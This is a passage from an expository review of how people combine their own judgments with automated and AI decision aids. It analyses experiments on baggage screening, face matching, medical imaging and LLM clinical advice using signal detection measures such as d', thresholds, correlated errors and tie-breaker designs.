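A person reaches the "best" values above only by moving the threshold the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar also examined what happens when people move it too little or too much, which they treat as trusting the aid too little or too much. The next table illustrates their analysis for a person with an unaided d' of 1. Each column gives the distance the person moves the threshold as a multiple of the best distance.

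| Aid's d' | Ignores the aid | Half as far | Best distance | Twice as far | Four times as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A weak aid can do harm if the person trusts it too much. At four times the best distance, performance with the weakest aid falls from 1.00 to 0.73, because the aid's poor verdicts override the person's better evidence. Trusting a weak aid too little only loses a small benefit.

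With a strong aid, the danger is trusting it too little. A person who moves their threshold half as far as the aid deserves still does far better than they would alone, but d' falls from 3.00 to 2.74, and they make about 184 more errors in 10,000 cases than the aid would by itself. Trusting the aid too much does almost no harm, since the ideal person would hardly ever overrule it. If the person and the aid are equally sensitive, combining their judgments offers a real benefit with little risk of doing worse than either alone.

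Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should be most careful when the human and the aid differ greatly in sensitivity, because the possible gain is then small and modest errors in trust can outweigh it. They acknowledge that a weak aid might still be worth having if it saves effort or helps an operator follow what is happening, and that an aid that improves detection might add to the operator's workload.

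### When the human and the aid make the same mistakes

All the rules so far assume that the aid's errors are independent of the person's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how much this assumption matters with a medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI simply repeats what the doctor has already seen in the same scan, the second flag leaves the probability at 6.5%.

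Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive how well an ideal combination can perform when the two parties' errors are correlated. In the notation used here, with ρ for the correlation between their evidence once the true answer is fixed, their result corresponds to

best combined d' = √[(d'₁² + d'₂² − 2ρ × d'₁ × d'₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

If two judges each have a d' of 1, combining their judgments gives a d' of 1.41 when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0, 1.20 when it is 0.4, and 1.08 when it is 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.4 between people and image classifiers, and about 0.7 between two people, on 4,800 images that included deliberately noisy ones. On that task, a person would therefore gain more from working with a machine than with another person of equal skill. The classifiers were convolutional neural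 networks, an older kind of image-recognition system. A statistical model combined the answers, so the results show how much information was available rather than how well people would have used it.

As the correlation ρ between the two parties' errors rises, the best combined performance falls until ρ reaches the ratio of the weaker party's sensitivity to the stronger's. For the screener and the strong aid, that ratio is one third, and at that correlation the best combined d' is 3.00, so the screener's reading adds nothing. At higher correlations, the combined d' rises above 3.00 again because an ideal combination can use the screener's reading to estimate the error that the two share and subtract it. That would mean treating the screener's impression of a weapon as a reason to be slightly less suspicious of the bag. A computer could do this if it knew ρ accurately, but a screener probably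 could not.

When a person sees only the aid's verdicts, shared errors make wrong advice look right. If the aid mistakes a hairdryer for a pistol, the hairdryer is likely to look like a pistol to the screener too. In the illustration with sensitivities of 1 and 3, a correlation of 0.4 lowers the screener's sensitivity to the quality of the advice from 1.0 to about 0.3. Above a correlation of about 0.56, the screener would on average find wrong verdicts more believable than correct ones. Assuming that sensitivity to the quality of the advice equals unaided sensitivity therefore overestimates it whenever the person and the AI tend to misjudge the same cases. Meyer and Kuchar likewise warn that their estimates of the benefit of aids are probably too high, because an aid and its operator often receive correlated information.

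*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and language-model forecasts had positively correlated errors, both on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and in predictions of effect sizes in social-science experiments. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.75, the paper's method for combining the two did no better than the human alone when the human's information was precise, but it improved on the human as that information became noisier. The correlation, ρ, has to be estimated for each task. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model of Steyvers and colleagues to language models and learns ρ from past answers.

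People who overlook the correlation between an aid's verdict and their own evidence count the shared evidence twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a person and an AI each estimate a quantity by averaging cues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A weak AI does harm in this model through correlation neglect.

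In one of the model's cases, two thirds of the AI's cues overlap with the person's, and the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with. Precision is the inverse of the error variance. By the model's formulas, the AI then helps only if its precision is more than about 0.7 times the person's. Above about 1.1 times, the AI alone does better than the person with the AI. The person and the AI together therefore outperform either one alone only within this narrow range, which disappears if the overlap exceeds 75%. Improving the AI does not widen the range if the AI learns more of what people already know, so the paper recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss.

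## How efficiently do people use decision aids?

The best contingent criterion and optimal weighting set the limit on how well a person can perform with a given aid. Since 2017, psychologists have measured how close people come to that limit in a series of experiments. They test the same people with and without an aid, calculate how well each person would have performed under each combination rule, and compare that with how they actually performed. In this research, a person uses an aid efficiently if their aided sensitivity is close to the best possible for that person and that aid.

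### Sorting dots with a 93%-accurate aid

Bartlett and McCarley's dot images mixed blue and orange almost evenly, with each pixel having a 52% chance of showing the dominant colour. Participants imagined they were sorting samples of a fictional mineral. The experimenters told them the aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3. The aid's verdict appeared for a second before each image, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid.

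Bartlett and McCarley ran the experiment three times, with 40, 37 and 36 people. In the first and third versions, the aid named a colour and gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it named only the colour. In the third, participants also gained five points for a right answer and lost five for a wrong one.

The aid helped in all three versions. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. But they would have been right 93% of the time if they had ignored the images and copied the aid. The published differences imply an average d' of about 2.2 without the aid and 2.7 with it. The table shows the gap between the sensitivity each rule predicts and the sensitivity participants achieved, across all three experiments.

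| Rule | Predicted aided d' minus observed aided d' |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either party does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip on disagreement | −0.27 |

Only the coin flip did worse than the participants. The points and the strength ratings made no measurable difference to how much the aid helped. It raised d' by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. These comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from either, but people who saw the ratings fell far short of the performance the ratings made possible.

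It is puzzling that participants neglected the ratings, because using them well did not require difficult arithmetic. Uniform weighting, which adds the two readings, would have done almost as well as optimal weighting. Bartlett and McCarley suggest an even simpler rule: accept the aid's answer when its rating is high, and otherwise go by one's own judgement. For a person with a d' of 2.2, the best cut-off is a rating of about 0.6. By calculation, this rule would make the person right 96% of the time, slightly more often than the best possible user of the aid's verdicts alone. Bartlett and McCarley think participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort.

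Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, repeated the task and found similarly poor performance when the aid expressed the strength of its evidence in several other ways, including a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal description, and a verbal description with a spatial display. This suggests that people's poor performance was not simply due to difficulty interpreting a bare number.

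Building the aid into the display may improve accuracy but reduce speed. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people make speeded judgements with an automated aid integrated into the task display, in some conditions with a second visual support. Both arrangements raised sensitivity, but people processed the information less efficiently, in terms of speed, than they did without support. The results also depended strongly on which display a person used first, so the study gives little guidance on which one to install.

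### Larger shortfalls with better aids

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave participants an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved participants' sensitivity. Yet participants came closest to the best performance possible with the aid they had when it was right 60% of the time, and fell furthest short when it was highly reliable.

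This result makes sense because an aid that is barely better than chance should get almost no weight, so a person who gives every aid too little weight will use a poor one nearly correctly. The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical person whose unaided d' is 2.2 and who always shifts their threshold by 0.4 standard deviations to favor the aid's answer, however good the aid is. The two answers are correct equally often, and the two kinds of error are equally bad.

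| Aid's accuracy | Best distance to move the threshold | Best possible aided d' | Aided d' if the person always moves it 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.18 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| 85% | 0.79 | 2.79 | 2.64 |
| 96% | 1.44 | 3.74 | 2.90 |

With the 60% aid, this person moves the threshold twice as far as they should but loses almost no accuracy as a result. The 96% aid improves their accuracy the most, but they also fall furthest short of what they could achieve with it. They are right 93% of the time, less often than the aid alone.

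A difficult task should have a similar effect, because a person with weaker evidence ought to move the threshold further. With a 93%-accurate aid, the best shift is 1.2 for a person with a d' of 2.2 and 2.64 for a person with a d' of 1. If both shift it by only 0.4, the first person's accuracy falls about 3 percentage points short of the best possible, and the second person's falls nearly 14 points short.

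*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested both predictions on 127 people, using data from 2023. Aid reliability and task difficulty varied between groups. The benchmark was the best contingent criterion, calculated with the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. Aided performance was below this benchmark throughout, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The study concludes that people do not increase their reliance on an aid when it improves or when they need it more. This would matter in practice because organisations have most reason to buy an aid when it is good and the job is hard.

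### Baggage screening and face matching

The evidence so far suggests that people use an aid no better with meaningful material than in artificial tasks such as sorting dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was again right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied when the aid's advice appeared, how certain participants were about the target, and how common targets were. Performance was similar in all three and came closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of the rules compared. It was also much less efficient than in earlier work on abstract tasks.

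One possible reason is that a screener has to find the knife before judging it. If the aid reports a knife and the screener cannot see one, the screener may treat the failed search as strong evidence that the bag is safe. This problem does not arise with the dots because the evidence covers the whole image.

Face matching is deciding whether two faces, such as a traveller's and the one in their passport photograph, belong to the same person. This is surprisingly hard with strangers. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system before making their own. In all five, people with the system did worse than the system alone. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher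 and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that aided performance was closest to the least efficient rules it tested.

The type of error an aid makes may matter less than how people use the aid overall. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes another simulated baggage task, in which the thresholds of the participant and a 95%-accurate aid were varied independently. The aid's false alarms did no more damage than its misses, contrary to the earlier finding that false alarms are worse.

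The shortfall appears in several tasks, but these are laboratory simulations. Participants in the dot experiments had a single session of about 45 minutes, while a professional screener or border officer may use the same aid for years. Practice could help, though the dot participants underused the aid even with feedback after every answer.

### How much of the decision is the person's?

A person who gives an aid too little weight keeps too much of the decision for themselves. The responsibility measure of Douer and Meyer, the person's causal share in a decision, puts a number on this. It expresses uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a person is equally likely to accept or reject an item, the entropy of their action is 1 bit, and if they always do the same thing it is 0. The measure is a ratio of two entropies:

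responsibility = entropy of the action given the verdict / entropy of the action

The person's responsibility ranges from 0%, when the verdict completely determines the action, to 100%, when the action is unrelated to the verdict. Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns.

The measure describes an average over many decisions, so it does not determine who is to blame for a particular accident. The theoretical values also assume stable conditions and a user who knows how good the aid is.

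*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* compares the theoretical values with behaviour. In its first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items shown as rectangles. Forty percent of the items were defective, and these were longer on average. The aid showed red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. Students earned a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

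The experimenters varied how much the lengths overlapped, so that half of the students had enough information for a d' of 1 and the other half had enough for a d' of 2.3. Every student used one aid with a d' of 1 and another with a d' of 2.3, for 100 items each. Only the second 50 items with each aid counted.

For example, a weak inspector (d' of 1) with the strong aid (d' of 2.3) has a responsibility of 12%. After a red verdict, the probability of a defect is 82%, and the ideal inspector rejects about 98.1% of items, which leaves 0.136 bits of uncertainty about the action. After a green verdict, the ideal inspector rejects 1.3%, which leaves 0.100 bits. Red appears for 42.5% of items, so the average is 0.116 bits. If the verdict is unknown, the uncertainty is 0.98 bits, because this inspector rejects about 42% of all items. Responsibility is the ratio of these two uncertainties, 0.116 /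 0.98.

The students' measured responsibility in this case was 46%. Their average thresholds were about −1.0 after red and +1.0 after green, when the best values were −1.95 and +1.95. Repeating the calculation with the students' thresholds gives 47%, so the difference in thresholds explains essentially the whole discrepancy. Behaviour changes less than the jump from 12% to 46% suggests, because entropy rises steeply when a nearly certain action becomes slightly less certain. The ideal inspector follows about 98% of the aid's verdicts, and an inspector with the students' thresholds follows about 90%.

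A second experiment, with 30 other students who all had a d' of 1, repeated this case and added an aid with the same sensitivity but a very low threshold. The table covers both experiments. Felt responsibility is the average of three ratings from 1 to 7.

| Student's d' | Aid | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility | Best aided d' | Observed aided d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
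| 1.0 | d' 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | d' 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | d' 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | d' 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | d' 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | d' 2.3, very low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Measured responsibility was close to the theoretical value in most cases. The large exception in both experiments was a weak inspector with a strong aid, the same combination in which *Leaving money on the table* found the largest shortfall.

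Some of the lost sensitivity did not come from misusing the aid. Skilled students with the weak aid separated their thresholds by the right amount, but their d' was still 0.2 below the best possible. The experimenters set the students' sensitivity through their choice of rectangles and did not test them without an aid, so the students may have judged lengths less well than the rectangles allowed.

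The students had a different problem with the low-threshold aid, which showed red for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones. When it showed green, the item had a 99% chance of being intact, so the best threshold was +4.6, but the students' average was +0.6. After red, which appeared for about 80% of items, they were close to the best threshold. In the terms used for alarms, their compliance with red was about right, but their reliance on green was far too low. Their aided d' was only 1.0, no higher than the rectangles alone allowed.

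Students generally felt more responsible when they contributed more. Average felt and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions, though six averages are not many. The correlation doesn't show that students knew how much they contributed, because a 1-to-7 rating has no natural conversion into a percentage. Felt responsibility also depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on their measured contribution. Students also rated another person using the same aid as less responsible when the aid was better.

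### Why do people fall short?

The simplest explanation is that people move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern called "sluggish beta" that is also found in studies without aids. Bartlett and McCarley estimated average thresholds of −0.54 after "orange" advice and +0.60 after "blue" advice, while the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. The quality inspectors with strong aids also moved their thresholds about half as far as they should have.

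However, a person who never moves a threshold can produce much the same totals by following the aid on some disagreements and ignoring it on others. Bartlett and McCarley call this account discrete-state deferment and compared its fit with that of threshold shifts. Deferment scored 2374 and threshold shifts scored 2375 on their measure, where lower is better. The difference is less than the 3 points that count as considerable evidence for one account over the other.

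The next table shows how two quite different hypothetical users can have the same aided d' of 2.7. Each has an unaided d' of 2.2 and an aid with a d' of 3.

| | Moves the threshold by 0.31 | Follows the aid in 69% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Correct verdicts accepted | 92% | 96% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 21% | 73% |
| Sensitivity to the quality of the advice | 2.2 | 1.1 |

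The two users differ most in how they respond to wrong verdicts. Each participant in the dot experiments saw only about seven wrong verdicts in 100 aided trials, which may be why the fits were so close. More wrong verdicts would separate the accounts better, but would require a less accurate aid or many more trials.

To distinguish people who use thresholds from people who defer at random, Bartlett and McCarley propose varying signal strength, for example by making some images much easier than others. People who use thresholds will overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while people who defer at random will overrule it equally readily however sure they are of their own answer. Asking people how confident they are before their final decision would allow a similar test.

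Until such a test was available, Bartlett and McCarley preferred the threshold account. The deferment model fitted best if participants' rates of deference were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people had no common tendency. They contrasted this with the threshold account, in which thresholds were consistently too moderate across participants. But the interval they cite for the threshold after "orange", −0.70 to −0.39, is for the group's average. With 108 people in the analysis, an interval that wide suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 between individuals, so people may have differed greatly under either account. A spread this large would also help to explain why aided sensitivity averaged only 2.7, when a person with the average thresholds would reach about 3.0.

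Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the accounts again in two experiments. People judged from uncertain numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the readings were harder to tell apart for some groups than for others. A mixed model, in which people choose at random on each trial between using a shifted threshold and deferring to the aid, fitted better than either account alone. A mixture is more flexible than its parts, so the better fit doesn't prove that people alternate between two strategies, but it does cast doubt on the idea that small threshold shifts fully explain how people use the aid.

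Probability matching predicts aided sensitivity in the dot experiments quite well, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it for rough forecasts. However, it describes people's actual behavior poorly. A participant with a d' of 2.2 who followed the aid in 93% of disagreements would overrule only about 1% of its verdicts, and their thresholds would appear near −2.0 and +2.0. The participants' actual thresholds were far less extreme. Probability matching also does not fit the baggage experiments, where deferring to the aid half of the time described the results better.

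People may also misjudge their own skill. The best threshold depends on how good a person believes they and the aid are, so mistaken beliefs can produce a small shift even in someone who reasons perfectly. By the formula for the best c, the thresholds in the dot experiments would be ideal for a person who believed their own d' was about 4.6 instead of 2.2, or for one who knew their own d' but thought the aid was right only 78% of the time. A person with accurate beliefs who was reluctant to move the threshold would show the same thresholds.

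*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* attributes the excessive responsibility of weak inspectors to their overestimating their own ability. The evidence for this is mostly their thresholds, and the questionnaires support it only partly. In the second experiment, students rated their own ability at 4.1 out of 7 and that of the strong aid with the neutral threshold at 5.9, so they evidently knew it was better than they were, though they may have underestimated the difference. They rated the low-threshold aid at only 3.6, although it was equally sensitive. This is understandable, because its many false alarms made it right only 61% of the time, less often than a student with a d' of 1 could be alone.

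An experimenter could test beliefs directly by asking people to estimate their own accuracy and the aid's, correcting one estimate at a time, and checking whether their thresholds move. The dot experiments come close to this for the aid, because participants were told its accuracy and received feedback on every trial. Their underuse of the aid is therefore hard to explain by ignorance about it alone, but it could still reflect overconfidence or a reluctance to defer.

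A general inability to combine two opinions is a less likely cause. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people working with an automated aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. The comparison may favour the human pairs, though, because two partners of similar ability can do well by weighting their opinions equally, while a person with a much better aid must recognise that its opinion deserves more weight. Pairing people with a human as accurate as the aid, or with an aid no more accurate than they are, would show whether they have trouble working with a machine or deferring to a better judge.

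## How well do people tell correct AI advice from wrong advice?

The dot experiments produced too few wrong verdicts to show how well people recognise bad advice. Berger and colleagues used much more data, reanalysing ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The original studies date from 2019 to 2024, and most of the AI systems were specialised classifiers, not chatbots. Overall, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

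### Sticking with the first answer

The AI disagreed with the person's own answer in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so they accepted 20% of the wrong advice. These rates give

d' = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43

c = −½ (−0.41 − 0.84) = +0.63

Sensitivity was low, and people were reluctant to accept advice. Both values come from averages over ten very different tasks. Berger and colleagues estimated both separately for each dataset and found large differences between datasets.

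The averages still suggest that people lost more right answers through reluctance to accept the AI's answer than through poor discrimination. In 1,000 cases, there would be about 210 disagreements in which the AI is right and 130 in which the person is right. People were right in the end in about 175 of these 340 cases. With the same sensitivity and the best threshold (a c of about −1.1), they would have been right in about 215. With their actual threshold and double the sensitivity, they would have been right in about 200. If they had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have been right in 210.

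### A second person as tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues also tested an alternative to advice, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

Their model compares the accuracy of the two arrangements. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and p the AI's, and suppose that their errors are independent and that people never abandon an answer the AI shares. Then

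accuracy with advice = h × p + h × (1 − p) × (1 − wrong-acceptance rate) + (1 − h) × p × correct-acceptance rate

accuracy with a tie-breaker = h × p + h × (1 − p) × h + (1 − h) × p × h

In each formula, the first term covers the cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers those where only the person is right, and the third covers those where only the AI is right. The formulas differ only in how they treat disagreements. A tie-breaker sides with the AI in a share h of the cases where the AI is right and a share 1 − h of the cases where it is wrong. An advised person with a neutral threshold and a d' of 2 × z(h) would do the same.

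On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the formulas, a tie-breaker would bring accuracy to about 69%. A person with no ability to judge the advice could match that by switching to the AI's answer in just over half of the disagreements, chosen at random, and could reach 87% by always switching. People did badly on this task mainly because they accepted too little of the advice.

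When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. A tie-breaker would bring accuracy to about 95%. An advised person with a neutral criterion would have to accept 88% of the correct advice and only 12% of the wrong advice to match that, which is a d' of about 2.35. People's criterion was already close to neutral, so accepting more or less advice would not make up for a lack of discrimination.

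The model correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, which included conditions with AI explanations and groups of different skill. Its four errors all involved small or uncertain differences. However, the tie-breaker did better in most of the comparisons, so predicting it every time would have been right about 35 times. The model also takes its acceptance rates from the same data it predicts, so its success is better evidence that the formulas describe these experiments than that they would predict the results of a new one.

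The tie-breaker was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, but it required a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases. Its accuracy was about 10 points higher than with advice when the AI was right and about 12 points lower when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the tie-breaker would be less accurate than advice with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

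Berger and colleagues explain the tie-breaker's advantage partly by people's inability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but the pooled figures suggest more emphasis on how often tie-breakers sided with the AI. They did so in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. They were hardly better than advised people at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they sided with it far more often, and it was usually right. Their sensitivity was low because people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult. By these figures, people were right 69% of the time alone, so their d' would have been about 1 if their errors had been independent of the AI's.

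Berger and colleagues simulated tie-breaking by pairing answers that people had given without AI. Real tie-breakers would know that every case sent to them was disputed, and might look harder or become more hesitant. In the five studies that allowed the comparison, people gained 5.6 to 17 points over AI advice when their tie-breaker was a high performer, but lost 1 to 3.3 points when the tie-breaker was a low performer. An organisation with a few excellent diagnosticians could therefore reserve them for the disputed cases.

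### Counting only the disagreements

The d' of 0.43 is low partly because Berger and colleagues, following Guo and colleagues, count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. This is a sensible way to study how people change their minds, but it excludes cases where the person's own evidence supports correct advice, which lowers measured sensitivity.

In an invented example, a screener with an unaided d' of 1 first judges each bag using a neutral threshold, midway between the means of the distributions for harmless and dangerous bags. The AI then displays "threat" for 1,000 dangerous bags and 1,000 harmless ones, and the screener lowers the threshold to one standard deviation below that midpoint.

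| | Dangerous bags (correct advice) | Harmless bags (wrong advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Screener already thought "threat" | 691 | 309 |
| Screener switched to "threat" | 242 | 383 |
| Screener rejected the verdict | 67 | 308 |
| Advice accepted, all bags | 93% | 69% |
| Advice accepted, disagreements only | 78% | 55% |

Over all bags, d' is 1.0, the same as the screener's unaided sensitivity. Over only the bags on which the screener and the AI disagree, it falls to about 0.65. This subset excludes every dangerous bag that looked dangerous, and those were the bags on which the screener had good reason to believe the AI. The remaining dangerous bags all happened to look harmless, so the screener has only how harmless they looked to go by.

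The same pattern appears in the data of Berger and colleagues. Under the assumptions of the example, a person with an unaided d' of about 0.83 who moved their threshold a third of a standard deviation towards the AI's answer would accept 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice when they disagreed with the AI. These rates match the observed averages, and they are consistent with someone who is mediocre at the task but is not discarding evidence.

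If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the published averages also give rough acceptance rates over all cases:

| Cases counted | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| All cases | 82% | 55% | 0.79 | −0.52 |
| All cases, if people had ignored the AI | 73% | 43% | 0.77 | −0.22 |

The criterion changes sign when the analysis includes every case rather than only the disagreements, so the same people seem ready to accept advice instead of reluctant. The disagreements are the right cases for finding out whether people change their minds too rarely. Measuring how often a wrong answer from the AI becomes the final answer requires all the cases.

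The last row shows why the all-cases measure can mislead. A person who never looked at the advice would "accept" 43% of the wrong advice by making the same mistakes as the AI, and would have nearly the same d' as people who did read it. Sensitivity computed over all cases can therefore measure little more than how good people are at the task.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction attributed to either an AI or other people. The researchers had made up the predictions, and half were correct. People in the AI group followed 76% of the correct predictions and 45% of the wrong ones, with a reported d' of 0.87 and c of −0.32.

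Pearson and colleagues describe these values as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones and a bias towards answering "real". But their scoring rule defines a hit as a right answer when the guidance was correct and a false alarm as a wrong answer when it was incorrect, so the values measure how people responded to the guidance. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right about 67% of the time on such faces. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would have a d' of 0.88 and a c of 0. The guidance seems to have made people more inclined to agree with it without affecting how well they could tell when it was wrong. Its supposed source, AI or human, made no significant difference.

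### A better AI in a betting task

If people judged advice well, they should also respond to the quality of the AI that gives it. Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Pass*, varied that quality between groups. Participants decided whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. One group had a highly reliable AI, another had a less reliable one, and a control group had none. The researchers measured compliance, which here means following a recommendation to bet, and reliance, which means following a recommendation to pass. (A recommendation to pass is explicit, so this differs slightly from relying on an alarm's silence.)

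Accuracy, d' and reliance were higher with the highly reliable AI, but c and compliance did not change. Elder and colleagues conclude that people undervalued the recommendations, and that the AI helped mainly by telling them when not to bet. This may be because the payoffs encouraged betting, so people who were inclined to bet anyway would have learned little from being told to do so.

Elder and colleagues use signal detection theory to score performance on the bets, so d' measures aided sensitivity. A better AI can raise d' on its own, so the rise is not evidence that people recognised bad advice more often. The stable c means only that their overall inclination to bet stayed the same. People could have become more willing to accept recommendations both to bet and not to bet, and the effects on c would have cancelled out. The difference between compliance and reliance is the most informative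 result because it suggests that people adjusted to a better AI in only one direction.

### Medical images

In the recent study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements, compared with about 29% in the pooled data of Berger and colleagues. The AI, an image classifier, was right on 95 of the 100 test images. The published accuracies of the AI and the clinicians imply that d' in the disagreements was between about 1.45 and 1.83, and c between about −0.28 and −0.23.

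Even these clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis too rarely. The AI was right in between 434 and 450 of the 499 disagreements, and the clinicians' final answers were right in 412. The three professors accepted 66% of the AI diagnoses that differed from their own, and the senior residents accepted 84%. With the AI's help, the senior residents were 93.8% accurate and the professors 89.7%, although the professors had been much more accurate than the residents without it. The professors were right to trust their own readings more than the residents', but not more than this AI's.

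All the wrong advice came from five images, so an estimate of how well clinicians recognise wrong advice depends heavily on those particular images. The clinicians also gave their aided diagnoses three months after their unaided ones, so not every changed diagnosis can be attributed to the AI. Some clinicians would have changed their minds anyway, particularly the junior residents, whose unaided diagnoses were right only 54% of the time.

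Doctors using AI to examine the oesophagus for signs of cancer were more reluctant to accept correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that they disregarded correct suggestions and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct suggestions led them to fix a wrong first diagnosis in only 8%. These figures imply that they adopted at least 34% of the correct suggestions that contradicted their first answer. The true share is higher if, in some of the 16% of cases, doctors started with the right diagnosis and abandoned it even though the AI agreed with them. Experts did this significantly more often than non-experts.

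The best-known evidence that people accept too much AI advice comes from mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

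If every wrong rating on the second kind of mammogram matched the AI's suggestion, d' would be about zero for the inexperienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced group. These are minimum values because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category on the rating scale. Still, we would expect this difference between the groups if people judge advice mainly by their own reading of the image. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how high and low performers used advice.

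### Answers from language models

Language models often give advice in fluent text, which may seem believable whether or not it is correct. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians on diagnoses written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, 10 with a correct diagnosis and 11 with a deliberately wrong one. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right to accept or reject the diagnosis.

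Participants accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations (84%) and 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%), which gives a d' of 0.98 and a c of −0.49. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, and leaving them out would put d' between 0.9 and 1.3. Participants also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so they had noticed something was wrong but required too little evidence before accepting.

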